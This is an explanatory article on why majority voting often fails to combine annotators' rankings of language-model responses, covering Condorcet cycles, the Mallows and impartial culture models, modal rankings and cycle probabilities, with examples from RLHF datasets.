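# Why majority voting fails to produce consensus when annotators rank the same responses differently

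## What is a majority when annotators submit whole rankings?

Rank aggregation is the task of combining several people's rankings of the same items into a single ranking. The task arises in elections and in the development of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers pay people, called annotators, to read a prompt and several model-written responses to it, and to rank the responses from best to worst. Developers then use the rankings to train a model towards the kind of response people prefer, or to evaluate whether people prefer one model's responses to another's.

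Annotators often order the same responses differently. Majority voting resolves these disagreements well when there are only two responses. With three or more, it is no longer obvious what a majority has to agree on, and there may be no complete order that more than half of the annotators support.

### What annotators submit

The standard historical example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, mainly to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. The team split each ranking into its pairs and used them to train a reward model, a second model whose scores for responses guided InstructGPT's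 training.

About 40 contractors labelled the InstructGPT data, but to save money, most comparisons had only one labeller each. For most prompts, one person's ranking therefore represented everyone's, and there was no set of rankings to combine. Any disagreement between annotators was spread over thousands of different prompts and was combined only in the reward model.

Developers today mostly collect less than a full ranking from annotators. In the most common format, according to the 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the annotator marks whether response A is much better than B, somewhat better, equal, somewhat worse or much worse. Developers generally reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Lambert adds that nobody has published the balance between human and AI judgments used for the latest models.

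Recent datasets fit his description fairly well. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle sensitive information, has two responses for each training prompt and between two and six annotators, with a median of two. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has 31,250 human annotations, which are either ratings from 1 to 5 or strong or weak preferences between two responses. Complete rankings still appear, but not always from people. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) ranks five responses to each of 3,854 prompts using the scores of a single reward model, so there is no disagreement to resolve.

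In another format, annotators choose only their favourite response. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 sets of responses in the dataset, which is an unusually large overlap. But choosing a favourite out of four responses settles only three of the six pairs, leaving the order of the other three responses unknown.

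The clearest recent example of many people ranking the same responses is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset built on the same survey and reports an average of 16.7 participants per prompt. With that many rankings of the same four responses, a majority vote seems like the natural way to combine them.

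Having every annotator rank the same responses is also close to holding an election, but most annotation doesn't work this way. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares voting with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training used for InstructGPT. Theories of voting usually assume a fixed list of candidates and that every voter ranks the whole list. In RLHF, each annotator sees a small sample of an unlimited number of possible responses, with no guarantee about who judges which ones. When annotators judge different responses, there is no majority to count, and the conflict between them remains but is harder to see.

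### Three votes that share a name

A ranking is one annotator's complete order of the m responses, from best to worst, without ties. "ABC" means A above B above C. A profile is the collection of all n annotators' rankings of the same responses. An absolute majority is more than half of the annotators, so at least 6 out of 11. A plurality is the largest number of votes, which may be well under half.

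These distinctions hardly matter for two responses because, unless they tie, one has an absolute majority. There is also a good theoretical reason to accept the result. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) sets out a theorem, proved by Kenneth May in 1952, that simple majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. It treats all voters alike and both options alike, it produces a tie only where a single changed vote would break it, and an extra vote for an option never hurts that option.

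The theorem covers two options and no more. Once there are three responses, "take the majority vote" could be any of three instructions:

- Count complete rankings. Each annotator's whole order is one vote, and an order wins if more than half of the annotators submitted exactly that order. The order with the most votes, majority or not, is the modal ranking.
- Count first places. Each annotator votes for the response at the top of the ranking, and the rest of the order plays no part.
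- Count each pair. For A and B, ask how many annotators put A above B, wherever the two stand in the order, and do the same for every other pair. The verdict of more than half of the annotators on one pair is a pairwise majority.

A Condorcet winner is a response that wins the pairwise majority against every other response. It is named after Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French philosopher who proposed comparing options in pairs.

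Now take 11 annotators and three responses. Five annotators submit ABC, four submit BCA and two submit CAB.

| What is counted | Result | Absolute majority (6 or more)? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rankings | ABC 5, BCA 4, CAB 2 | None |
| First places | A 5, B 4, C 2 | None |
| A against B | A 7, B 4 | A |
| B against C | B 9, C 2 | B |
| C against A | C 6, A 5 | C |

No ranking has an absolute majority. ABC is the most common, but six of the eleven annotators submitted a different ranking. No response has an absolute majority of first places either, since A leads with a plurality of five. Each of the three pairwise contests does have a winner with at least six votes, but the results form a majority cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so there is no Condorcet winner.

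A ranks above B in 7 rankings (five ABC and two CAB), B above C in 9 (five ABC and four BCA), and C above A in 6 (four BCA and two CAB). These three majorities are different groups of people. Miller points out that "the majority" names one definite group only when a single question has exactly two options. With more options, there are usually several different but overlapping majorities.

In the example, the first two counts give the same numbers, 5, 4 and 2, only because each of the three rankings has a different response on top. Suppose two of the five ABC annotators had submitted ACB instead, keeping A first but swapping their lower places. A would still lead on first places with 5 votes, but the most common complete ranking, with 4 votes against 3 for ABC, would now be BCA, which puts A last.

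Counting pairs can also produce a winner when counting whole rankings and counting first places both end in ties. One of Miller's small profiles has three voters with the rankings ABC, BAC and CBA. Each of these rankings has one vote and each response has one first place, so both of those counts are tied. In pairwise comparisons, B beats A, B beats C and A beats C, each by 2 to 1. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the pairwise majorities form a complete order, BAC.

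If more than half of the annotators submit the same complete ranking, the response at its top has more than half of the first places. A response with more than half of the first places beats every other response in pairwise comparisons, since the annotators who put it first also put it above each rival. Neither implication holds in reverse. With four or more responses, as Miller notes, a Condorcet winner need not be anyone's first choice. An absolute majority for a complete ranking is the most demanding of the three results and the only one that directly gives a full order.

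### Errors and real differences

None of these counts reflects why the annotators disagree. Their disagreement has two quite different possible explanations, and what "consensus" means depends on which one applies.

On the first, the question has a right answer and some annotators missed it. If the 11 annotators ranked three summaries of a report by how few factual mistakes each contains, one order is correct, and annotators who submitted another order misread something, were tired or hurried. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, lists fatigue over long sessions among the sources of such errors, along with the annotator's mood, the examples they saw before and the framing of the question.

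Consensus in this case means recovering the correct order. The rankings are evidence of that order, like repeated readings from an unreliable thermometer, and a good method of combining them finds it more often than other methods do. An expert with enough time could check the result. If the four BCA annotators were wrong, overruling them does them no harm, since they too presumably wanted the correct order.

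The other explanation is that the annotators want different things. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people prefer a reply that draws on the user's faith, others a secular one. Let A be the religious reply and C the secular one, and add a reply B that mixes the two. The 11 rankings then make sense. Five annotators want religious comfort and prefer the mixture to a purely secular reply. Four like the mixture best and the religious reply least. The last two want a reply that is either religious or secular, preferably secular, and like the mixture least.

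Consensus here can only mean a compromise that the annotators could accept, because nobody has made a mistake and there is no correct order to recover. What makes a compromise acceptable is itself open to argument. One reason to choose reply B is that only two of the eleven annotators ranked it last, compared with four for A and five for C. But seven of them preferred A to B. Checking the facts more carefully won't settle which reason should count for more.

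It is not clear that every annotator should count equally. Ouyang and colleagues say that where annotators disagree, the average preference may be the wrong target. They suggest that for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, one might want to give more weight to annotators from that group. This would deliberately break the first of May's conditions. It is at least a serious proposal for dividing influence over a result that people have to live with, though it would be an odd way to estimate a fact unless members of the group also knew more about the matter.

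Dai and Fleisig make a similar distinction. The principles theorists use to judge voting rules are meant for cases without an obvious ground truth. Dai and Fleisig argue that RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with a different problem, predicting judgments on new responses from judgments on old ones. They consider this focus reasonable as long as annotators do not meaningfully disagree.

Some disagreement fits neither explanation well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI paper, reports significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task in much the same way and were trying to be consistent, and notes that pairs of similar responses have no unambiguous right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* starts from the idea that several responses to an open-ended prompt may be equally valid. If a ranking doesn't allow ties, an annotator who sees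 no difference between two responses must still order them. That order is close to random, but the profile records it in the same way as a real preference.

Rankings alone don't show why annotators disagree, because the profile 5, 4, 2 is the same whether slips or differences in taste produced it. Finding out requires collecting more than the order. One option is to have the same people rank the same responses again some weeks later, assuming that slips will mostly change and tastes will mostly stay. Another is to ask for reasons. *PrivacyAlign* records a written rationale with each preference, and 44% of the annotations in the dataset from Zhang and colleagues come with an explanation.

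Hitzig and colleagues asked participants to rate criteria for a good response to each prompt and gave them the option of writing their own. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants on average favoured leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but also favoured including the Islamic context that explains the practice. A person who holds the first view and a person who holds the second will rank the same responses differently, however carefully they read.

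OpenAI likewise concluded that some of the disagreement in its survey reflects value trade-offs and cultural divides that no single default can satisfy, but it had picked prompts for which the ideal behaviour may be subjective. Zhang and colleagues used everyday prompts and found that people within each of five countries differ widely in the values they favour, though they had hand-picked the responses to represent opposing values. Real differences certainly exist, but it is much less certain how much of the disagreement in ordinary annotation they explain. Most profiles probably contain both real differences and mistakes, and a single ranking may too. For example, an annotator can put A above B out of taste and C last because they misread it.

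## Why does a complete ranking so rarely win a majority?

A complete ranking rarely wins an absolute majority because even a few responses can be ordered in many ways, and swapping any two of them produces a different ranking. Annotators can therefore agree on nearly everything and still vote for different rankings.

### The number of possible rankings

An annotator ranking m responses can put any of the m first, any of the remaining m − 1 second, and so on. The number of possible rankings is therefore m × (m − 1) × … × 1, written m! ("m factorial"). Three responses have 6 possible rankings, four have 24, seven have 5,040 and nine have 362,880. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time.

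Suppose that annotators rank at random, so that each ranking is an independent draw in which all m! orders are equally likely. This assumption is called impartial culture. With five annotators and four responses, the second annotator avoids the first one's ranking with probability 23/24, the third avoids both earlier rankings with probability 22/24, and so on. The probability that all five rankings differ is

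23/24 × 22/24 × 21/24 × 20/24 ≈ 0.64.

With seven responses, the same calculation starts at 5039/5040 and gives a probability of about 0.998 that all five orders differ. A majority requires at least three of the five annotators to submit the same order, which has a probability of about 1.6% with four responses and about 4 in 10 million with seven.

The same problem arises with other labels that have very many possible values, such as translations and sentence diagrams. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) study these along with rankings in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*. They point out that exact agreement becomes rarer as the number of possible labels grows, and that majority voting works only if there are few enough possible labels for some annotators to give the same one.

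Annotators don't rank at random. If one response answers the question and another is gibberish, nearly everyone will rank the answer higher. So the more interesting case is when annotators are all trying to find the same correct order and are fairly good at it.

### Annotators who share a true ranking

The standard model of this case is the Mallows model, which goes back to Condorcet. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) describes it as a procedure. There is one true ranking, and an annotator compares every pair of responses, getting each comparison right with the same probability p, greater than 1/2. If the comparisons contain a cycle, they can't be written as a ranking, so the annotator discards them all and starts again.

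The probability of ending up with a particular ranking depends only on its Kendall tau distance from the true ranking, which is the number of pairs that the two order differently. If that distance is d, then

probability of the ranking = φ^d / Z, where φ = (1 − p)/p.

Each misordered pair multiplies the probability by φ, which is less than 1. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all m! rankings add up to 1:

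Z = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

Every annotator submits the true ranking at φ = 0, and the model becomes impartial culture at φ = 1. The true ranking has d = 0, so its probability is 1/Z.

Suppose there are four responses and p = 0.75, which makes φ = 1/3. Four responses form six pairs, and an annotator gets all six right with probability 0.75^6, or about 18%. About 49% of attempts contain a circle, and the annotator discards those attempts. Among the rest, the true ranking's share is 0.178/0.508, or about 35%. The formula gives the same share, 1/Z, since Z is 4/3 × 13/9 × 40/27 ≈ 2.85.

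The table gives the probability that an annotator produces the true ranking, for several numbers of responses. An annotator correctly orders two responses that are neighbours in the true ranking with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 75% at φ = 1/3 and 62.5% at φ = 0.6. Annotators order responses that are further apart correctly more often. The last column shows the average share of all pairs that an annotator orders correctly at φ = 1/3.

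| Responses (m) | Possible rankings | True ranking, φ = 1/3 | True ranking, φ = 0.6 | Pairs in the right order, φ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 52% | 32% | 79% |
| 4 | 24 | 35% | 15% | 82% |
| 5 | 120 | 23% | 6% | 84% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 10% | 1% | 88% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 5% | 0.2% | 90% |

The true ranking is always the most likely, but with four or more responses its probability is well below half at both noise levels. At φ = 1/3 with nine responses, annotators order 90% of the pairs correctly on average, yet only about one in twenty submits the true ranking.

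Most of the votes that don't go to the true ranking go to rankings that are nearly right. With four responses at φ = 1/3, three rankings differ from the true one by a single swap of neighbours. Each has a probability of about 12%, so together they get as many votes as the true ranking. Another 19% of votes go to the five rankings with two misordered pairs. A vote on complete rankings gives these annotators no credit for the pairs they ordered correctly, so a ranking that swaps only the last two responses is treated the same as one that reverses the whole order.

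The true ranking gets half of the votes on average when Z equals 2. For that, annotators would have to order neighbouring responses correctly about 82% of the time with four responses, 90% with seven and 92% with nine. That accuracy may be realistic when the responses differ greatly in quality, but it would be hard to reach when several of them are about equally good.

It is much easier for one response to win a majority of first places than for a complete ranking to win a majority. In this model, at φ = 1/3, the best response comes first in about two thirds of rankings, and this share hardly changes between four responses and nine. A clear majority of annotators can therefore agree on the best response even when no complete ranking comes close to a majority.

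The Mallows model's main simplifications probably make agreement look easier than it is. For example, Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) show in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* that if φ stays fixed while m grows, rankings agree with the true one on a larger share of pairs on average, as the last column of the table illustrates. A variant that raises φ as m grows, so that this share stays constant, fitted the real data they examined better. Keeping the share at its four-response level of 82% requires φ ≈ 0.45 with seven responses, which lowers the true ranking's probability from the table's 10% to about 2%.

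The model also uses the same single parameter for all pairs. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) fits it to 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, each from a different customer. Customers agreed fairly well on putting fatty tuna at the top and cucumber roll at the bottom, but they split close to 50–50 on many neighbouring pairs in the middle. A single parameter can't reproduce both these even splits and the clearer preferences at the ends. Even splits also make it harder for any complete ranking to win a majority. If annotators are evenly divided on one neighbouring pair, and this division is unrelated to the rest of their order, swapping that pair in any ranking gives another ranking with about the same number of votes. Two such pairs that don't overlap divide the vote four ways.

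Finally, the model assumes that there is one true ranking, so it accounts for errors but not for differences in taste. Suppose half of the annotators prefer one order of four responses and half prefer its reverse, with φ = 1/3 for both groups. No ranking then has a probability above 18%. Even without errors, each order would get only half of the votes, which is not a majority.

### The case for the most common ranking

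One could drop the majority requirement and choose the modal ranking, the one given most often. *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) describes this as an ordinary plurality vote with the m! possible rankings of m responses as candidates. When the annotators' disagreements are errors, there is a serious argument for accepting even a winner with 10% of the vote as the consensus.

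In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2014) observe that nobody knows what kind of errors a crowd will make. The Mallows model is one guess, so they look for a rule that finds the true ranking under any reasonable pattern of errors, given enough votes.

The definition of "reasonable" uses a distance between rankings, which can be Kendall tau distance or any other measure that meets the usual mathematical conditions for a distance. A noise model is monotone for a distance if rankings closer to the truth are always more probable than rankings further away. A rule is robust for that distance if, under every such noise model, its probability of returning the true ranking approaches 1 as the number of votes grows. The goal is a rule that is robust for every possible distance.

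If rankings become less probable the further they are from the true ranking, the true ranking is the most probable, because it is the only one at distance zero. With enough independent votes, it also becomes the most common, so the modal ranking matches the true ranking.

The surprising part of the result is that the usual alternatives fail. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the modal ranking is the only rule with this property in the union of three large families:

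- Generalised scoring rules turn each ranking into a list of numbers, add up the lists and decide by comparing the totals. The theorem covers those that meet a mild technical condition, which rules out a rule giving one result at a single profile and a different result at practically all the profiles around it. Most well-known rules belong here, including those that award points for each position and those that eliminate the weakest candidate round by round.
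- Pairwise-majority-consistent rules return the order given by the pairwise majorities whenever those majorities form a complete order.
- Position-dominance-consistent rules put A above B if, for every k from 1 to m − 1, more annotators have A than B among their top k, provided these comparisons give a complete order.

Taking the majority vote on each pair of responses can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose the true ranking is BAC, and 4/9 of annotators submit it, 3/9 submit ABC and 2/9 submit ACB. The true ranking is the most common, but A is above B in 5/9 of the rankings, B is above C in 7/9 and A is above C in all of them. The pairwise majorities therefore form the order ABC, and collecting more votes in the same proportions won't change that. A majority vote on first place also gives the wrong answer, since 5/9 of annotators put A first.

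How much weight this deserves depends on whether annotators make errors like those in the example, where 2/9 of them submit ACB, which misorders two pairs, and nobody submits BCA, which misorders only one. This pattern isn't monotone for Kendall tau distance, so it counts as reasonable only under a different and rather artificial distance. The uniqueness proof also relies on the freedom to choose the distance. For any profile with a single most common ranking, Caragiannis and colleagues construct a distance under which that ranking is the truth and the profile's frequencies are the error probabilities. A rule that is robust for every distance then has to return the most common ranking. Requiring such robustness comes close to assuming that the most common ranking is the true one.

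If errors do become rarer as Kendall tau distance from the true ranking grows, the modal ranking is not the only rule that works. The same three researchers show in their 2015 paper that all pairwise-majority-consistent and position-dominance-consistent rules also find the truth in the limit. The modal ranking's advantage is that it can handle stranger errors, such as when a misleading feature causes many annotators to make the same combination of mistakes. It still gives the right answer as long as fewer annotators were misled in any one way than got everything right. A similar result holds when voters approve sets of candidates and the rule selects a committee. *Evaluating approval-based multiwinner voting in terms of robustness to noise* (2020) identifies a modal committee rule as the one that withstands all reasonable noise.

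The more practical difficulty is that the rule needs a very large number of votes. The theorem applies as that number goes to infinity, and the example in *Modal Ranking* is a technology company that asks fans to rank product prototypes and can expect millions of answers. Caragiannis and colleagues warn that unless voters vastly outnumber the alternatives, each ranking is likely to appear at most once, and the rule then gives no useful guidance. If every ranking appears once, they are all tied for most common, and the result depends entirely on how the tie is broken.

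In a favourable case with four responses, 17 annotators (roughly the average number of annotators per prompt in the CoVal dataset) and a Mallows model with φ = 1/3, about six annotators would submit the true ranking and about two would submit each of its three nearest neighbours. The modal ranking would usually be right, but six votes are well short of the nine needed for a majority. With seven responses and φ = 0.6, the probability that none of the 17 submits the true ranking is about 83%. When that happens, the modal ranking must be wrong, because it is always one that somebody submitted.

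The modal ranking is also a poor rule for differences in taste. Suppose five annotators submit BAC and four submit CBA. BAC wins and A comes second. Now two of the five move A to first place and submit ABC instead. That leaves four votes for CBA, three for BAC and two for ABC, so CBA wins and A drops to last place because two people moved it up. Rules that avoid this are called monotonic, and Caragiannis and colleagues acknowledge that theirs isn't. They reply that conditions like monotonicity were designed for subjective opinions and ideas of fairness, whereas their rule is for questions with a right answer. That defence is reasonable, but it means that anyone using the modal ranking needs to know whether their annotators disagree about taste or about a question with a right answer.

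### Ranking responses by their first places

Counting first places avoids the m! problem, because there are only m options to vote for. Listing the responses by how many first places each received gives a full order, but this works badly because responses near the bottom almost never come first.

In the Mallows model, the response at position i of the true ranking comes first with probability

φ^(i−1) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

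Each step down the true ranking multiplies a response's chance of being ranked first by φ. At φ = 1/3, one of the two worst responses comes first in 1 ranking out of 10 when there are four responses, 1 out of 273 when there are seven and 1 out of 2,460 when there are nine. Until one of the two is ranked first, they are tied at zero first places, so the count doesn't show which is better.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove this in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* To find the true ranking with at least 75% probability, ranking by first places needs a number of votes that grows at least as fast as (1/φ)^m, which is exponential in the number of responses, m. The proof compares two possible true rankings that differ only in the order of the last two responses. If neither of those responses receives a first-place vote, the votes are equally likely under both rankings, so they can't show which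 one is true, and no method of breaking the tie can be right about both.

At φ = 1/3, the inequality in the proof requires at least 69 votes for seven responses and at least 615 for nine. Each additional response roughly triples the requirement. Under rules based on pairwise majorities, the number of votes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of responses, m.

The theorem is about recovering the whole order. An experiment with real people suggests that first places are much better at identifying the best response. In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, ten cents to rank four items with a known correct order. Some workers ranked pictures by the number of dots in them, and others ranked sliding-tile puzzles by how many moves each was from its solution.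 The researchers made the dot task harder by using more similar numbers of dots, and the puzzle task harder by choosing puzzles that were all further from their solutions. They collected about 20 rankings of each set, 3,200 for each kind of task, and tested several rules on random groups of ten workers.

In simulations based on the Mallows model, counting first places was the worst of the five methods at identifying the top item. It was never the worst with real workers, which Mao and colleagues take as evidence that human errors differ from those in the standard models. But when the goal was the full order, counting first places made noticeably more mistakes than most of the other methods, both in the simulations and with real workers. These tests used only four items, and the theorem's minimum is still tiny at that size.

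## Why can majorities on pairs contradict one another?

Counting votes on pairs avoids the factorial problem, since every pair that isn't tied has a majority preference. But these preferences may not be consistent with any single ranking.

### Majorities with no common member

In the earlier profile of 11 annotators, every annotator has a consistent order, yet the majorities form a cycle. This is usually called the Condorcet paradox. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, dates it to 1785, when Condorcet noted that a vote can have no winner even with only three alternatives.

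The table shows which annotators support each verdict.

| Ranking | Annotators | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| BCA | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| CAB | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. This doesn't hold for majorities, because different people can make up the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C. Only the five ABC annotators belong to both majorities, and they put A above C, but the other six of the 11 annotators put C above A. Miller notes that a cycle always involves at least three majorities with no common member. Anyone who belonged to all of them would have circular preferences.

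The same count limits how large the majorities in a cycle can be. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts, so the three majorities can add up to at most twice the number of annotators (here 7 + 9 + 6 = 22). They can't all be larger than two thirds of the votes. Accepting only verdicts above that threshold would therefore prevent cycles of three, but in this profile only B over C would qualify. Longer cycles could still occur. If four annotators submit ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three votes to one.

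A cycle can even include a pair on which everyone agrees. In one of Miller's profiles, three voters submit the rankings ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. All three rank C above D, but majorities prefer D to A, A to B and B to C, which together would place D above C.

Pairwise majorities can form any pattern. Miller sets out a theorem that McGarvey proved in 1953. It shows that for any choice of winners across all the pairs of responses, some group of annotators, each with a consistent ranking, would produce exactly those majorities.

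The proof builds the profile from pairs of annotators. To make A beat B among four responses, it adds one annotator with the ranking ABCD and one with DCAB. Both rank A above B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their other votes cancel out. After two such annotators are added for each pair of responses, the chosen winner of each pair wins by two votes.

This construction takes m(m − 1) annotators for m responses, which is 12 for four responses and 72 for nine. Miller adds that Stearns later found constructions with at most m + 2 annotators, or m + 1 if m is odd, so ten annotators are enough to produce any pattern among nine responses. Four responses have six pairs and therefore 64 possible patterns of majorities. Of these, 24 are complete orders and the other 40 contain a cycle. The theorem doesn't establish how often such profiles occur, but it means that nobody can rule out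 a pattern without assuming something about the annotators.

### Cycles with and without a winner

With three responses and no ties, a cycle always means that there is no Condorcet winner. With four or more, a cycle may involve only the weaker responses. Two more of Miller's profiles, each with three voters, show the difference:

- The voters submit ADBC, BDCA and CDAB. D beats each of the other responses by 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner, although nobody ranks it first. A, B and C form a cycle below it.
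- The voters submit ABDC, BCDA and CADB. A, B and C form the same cycle, but now each of them beats D. There is no Condorcet winner, and the only thing the majorities settle is that D comes last.

A developer who only wants to know the best response can still use majority voting on the first profile, but majority voting doesn't produce a complete ranking from either profile.

If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the majorities must contain a cycle. Every response then loses to some other, so we can move from any response to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on without end. Since the number of responses is finite, this path must eventually return to a response it has already passed. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, that any set of responses with a cycle contains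 a cycle of three. Checking every set of three responses is therefore enough to find out whether a profile has a cycle.

Cycles leave part of the order intact unless a single cycle runs through all the responses. If there are no ties, the responses divide in exactly one way into an ordered list of groups. Each group is either a single response or a set of responses in a cycle, and every response in an earlier group beats every response in a later one. In Miller's first profile, D comes first, followed by the group containing A, B and C. In the second, that group comes first, followed by D.

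### How often random rankings produce a cycle

We can calculate the chance of a cycle with three annotators and three responses if we assume that all rankings are equally likely (impartial culture). Each annotator can rank the responses in 6 ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles.

For majorities to prefer A over B, B over C and C over A, each of these preferences needs at least two votes, or six in total. Each of the three annotators can contribute at most two, so all must contribute exactly two, which only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB do. Each of these rankings contradicts a different preference. If two annotators submitted the same ranking, the preference it contradicts would get at most one vote. The annotators must therefore submit one of each, which can happen in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The opposite cycle can also happen in 6 ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216,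 or about 5.6%.

With very many annotators, the probability approaches

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari write in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* that Guilbaud gave the equivalent expression for the chance of a winner but didn't explain his method.

If the three pairwise results were independent coin tosses, two of the eight equally likely patterns would be cycles, which gives the 1/4 in the formula. But the results aren't independent, because each annotator's ranking is consistent. In two thirds of random rankings, A is first or last, so it is above both B and C or below both. In the remaining third, A is in the middle, so it is above one and below the other. The comparisons of A with B and A with C therefore have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

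With many annotators, A's margins over B and over C behave like two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 1/3. A is the Condorcet winner when both margins are positive, which has probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30.4%. B and C have the same chance, and at most one response can win, so the probability of a Condorcet winner is three times that, or about 91.2%. The probability of a cycle is the remaining 8.8%.

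The chance that no Condorcet winner exists rises quickly with the number of responses. The last column of the table gives the limit of this chance as the number of annotators grows. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari credit Gehrlein with the underlying formulas for up to seven responses.

| Responses (m) | No Condorcet winner, 3 annotators | No Condorcet winner, very many annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
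| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 31.5% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 36.9% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 41.5% |

At ten responses, the limit is about 49%. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove that the chance of a winner in the limit falls with each additional response and approaches zero.

The table leaves out cycles below a winner, so it understates the problem for anyone who wants a full order. With three annotators and four responses, 11.1% of profiles have no winner, and in another 5.9% one response beats the other three while those three form a cycle, so about 17% of profiles contain a cycle. Longer lists have many more sets of three responses that could form one. Nine responses contain 84 such sets, and with very many annotators each has an 8.8% chance of forming a cycle, so a random profile has about seven of these cycles on average.

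### Very long lists of responses

Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Under impartial culture with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂m),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They use this to argue that a reward model generally can't reproduce the majorities, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

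When an odd number of annotators rank responses at random, cycles become very likely as the number of responses grows. If m responses are divided into separate groups of three, the order within one group is independent of the order within any other, and each group forms a cycle with probability at least 1/18. The probability that no group forms a cycle is therefore at most (17/18)^(m/3), which shrinks exponentially but slowly. By this bound, at least 16% of profiles with nine responses contain a cycle, and it takes 159 responses to raise that figure to 95%. The true probabilities are higher because the bound does not count cycles that include responses from different groups.

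Liu and colleagues also prove a version for responses of unequal quality. In what they call the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. An annotator fills the ranking from the top, picking each response at random from those left, with probabilities proportional to their weights. With equal weights, the model reduces to impartial culture. If A, B and C have weights 2, 1 and 1, the ranking ABC has probability 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4.

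The theorem for this model requires all the weights to stay between two fixed positive numbers, L and U, however many responses there are. Under the same condition, Liu and colleagues find that the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly in proportion to

m^(1 − n/h),

where h is half the number of annotators, rounded up, and "roughly" means ignoring logarithmic factors. For three annotators this is 1/√m, and for any even number it is 1/m. The probability still goes to zero if a minority of the annotators have arbitrary preferences, provided that more than half follow the model.

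Sauermann had already proved this rate for odd numbers of annotators under impartial culture. For three annotators, the probability is about 2.78/√m when m is large, a result she credits to May. That is about 28% for 100 responses and 9% for 1,000.

In the Luce model, an annotator prefers A to B with probability equal to A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is above 1/2 whenever A has the larger weight, so with enough annotators the majority prefers the response with the larger weight, and there is no cycle unless some weights are equal. The cycles in the theorem arise because the number of annotators stays fixed while the number of responses grows within the same range of weights. Many responses are then almost equally good, and a small panel can't order them reliably. The condition on the weights matters because, without an upper limit, one response could keep winning.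 If its weight grew faster than the number of its rivals, nearly every annotator would put it first.

The result also gives little information about lists of four to nine responses. The upper bound on the probability of a Condorcet winner contains the factor (2U/L)^(2n). If the best response beats the worst nine times out of ten, U/L is 9, and with three annotators the factor is 18^6, or about 34 million, which makes the bound meaningless for a short list. The table above is more informative for lists of the length that annotators actually rank, but it assumes that they rank at random.

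### How realistic is impartial culture?

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that researchers consider impartial culture a highly unrealistic model of real preferences, and cites an argument that it makes Condorcet winners look much rarer than they are. The paper also reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters and spatial preferences. In this model, which is common in political science, voters and options are points in a space and voters prefer options closer to them. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options and in 59% with fifty. Under impartial culture, 15 voters have a Condorcet winner in 92% of cases with three options and in only 65% with seven.

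Cycles are also rarer when annotators are trying to find the same true ranking. In the Mallows model with three annotators and three responses, the probability of a cycle is 1.4% at φ = 1/3 and 4.0% at φ = 0.6, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that as the number of voters grows, the probability that the candidate favoured by the Mallows model is the Condorcet winner approaches 1.

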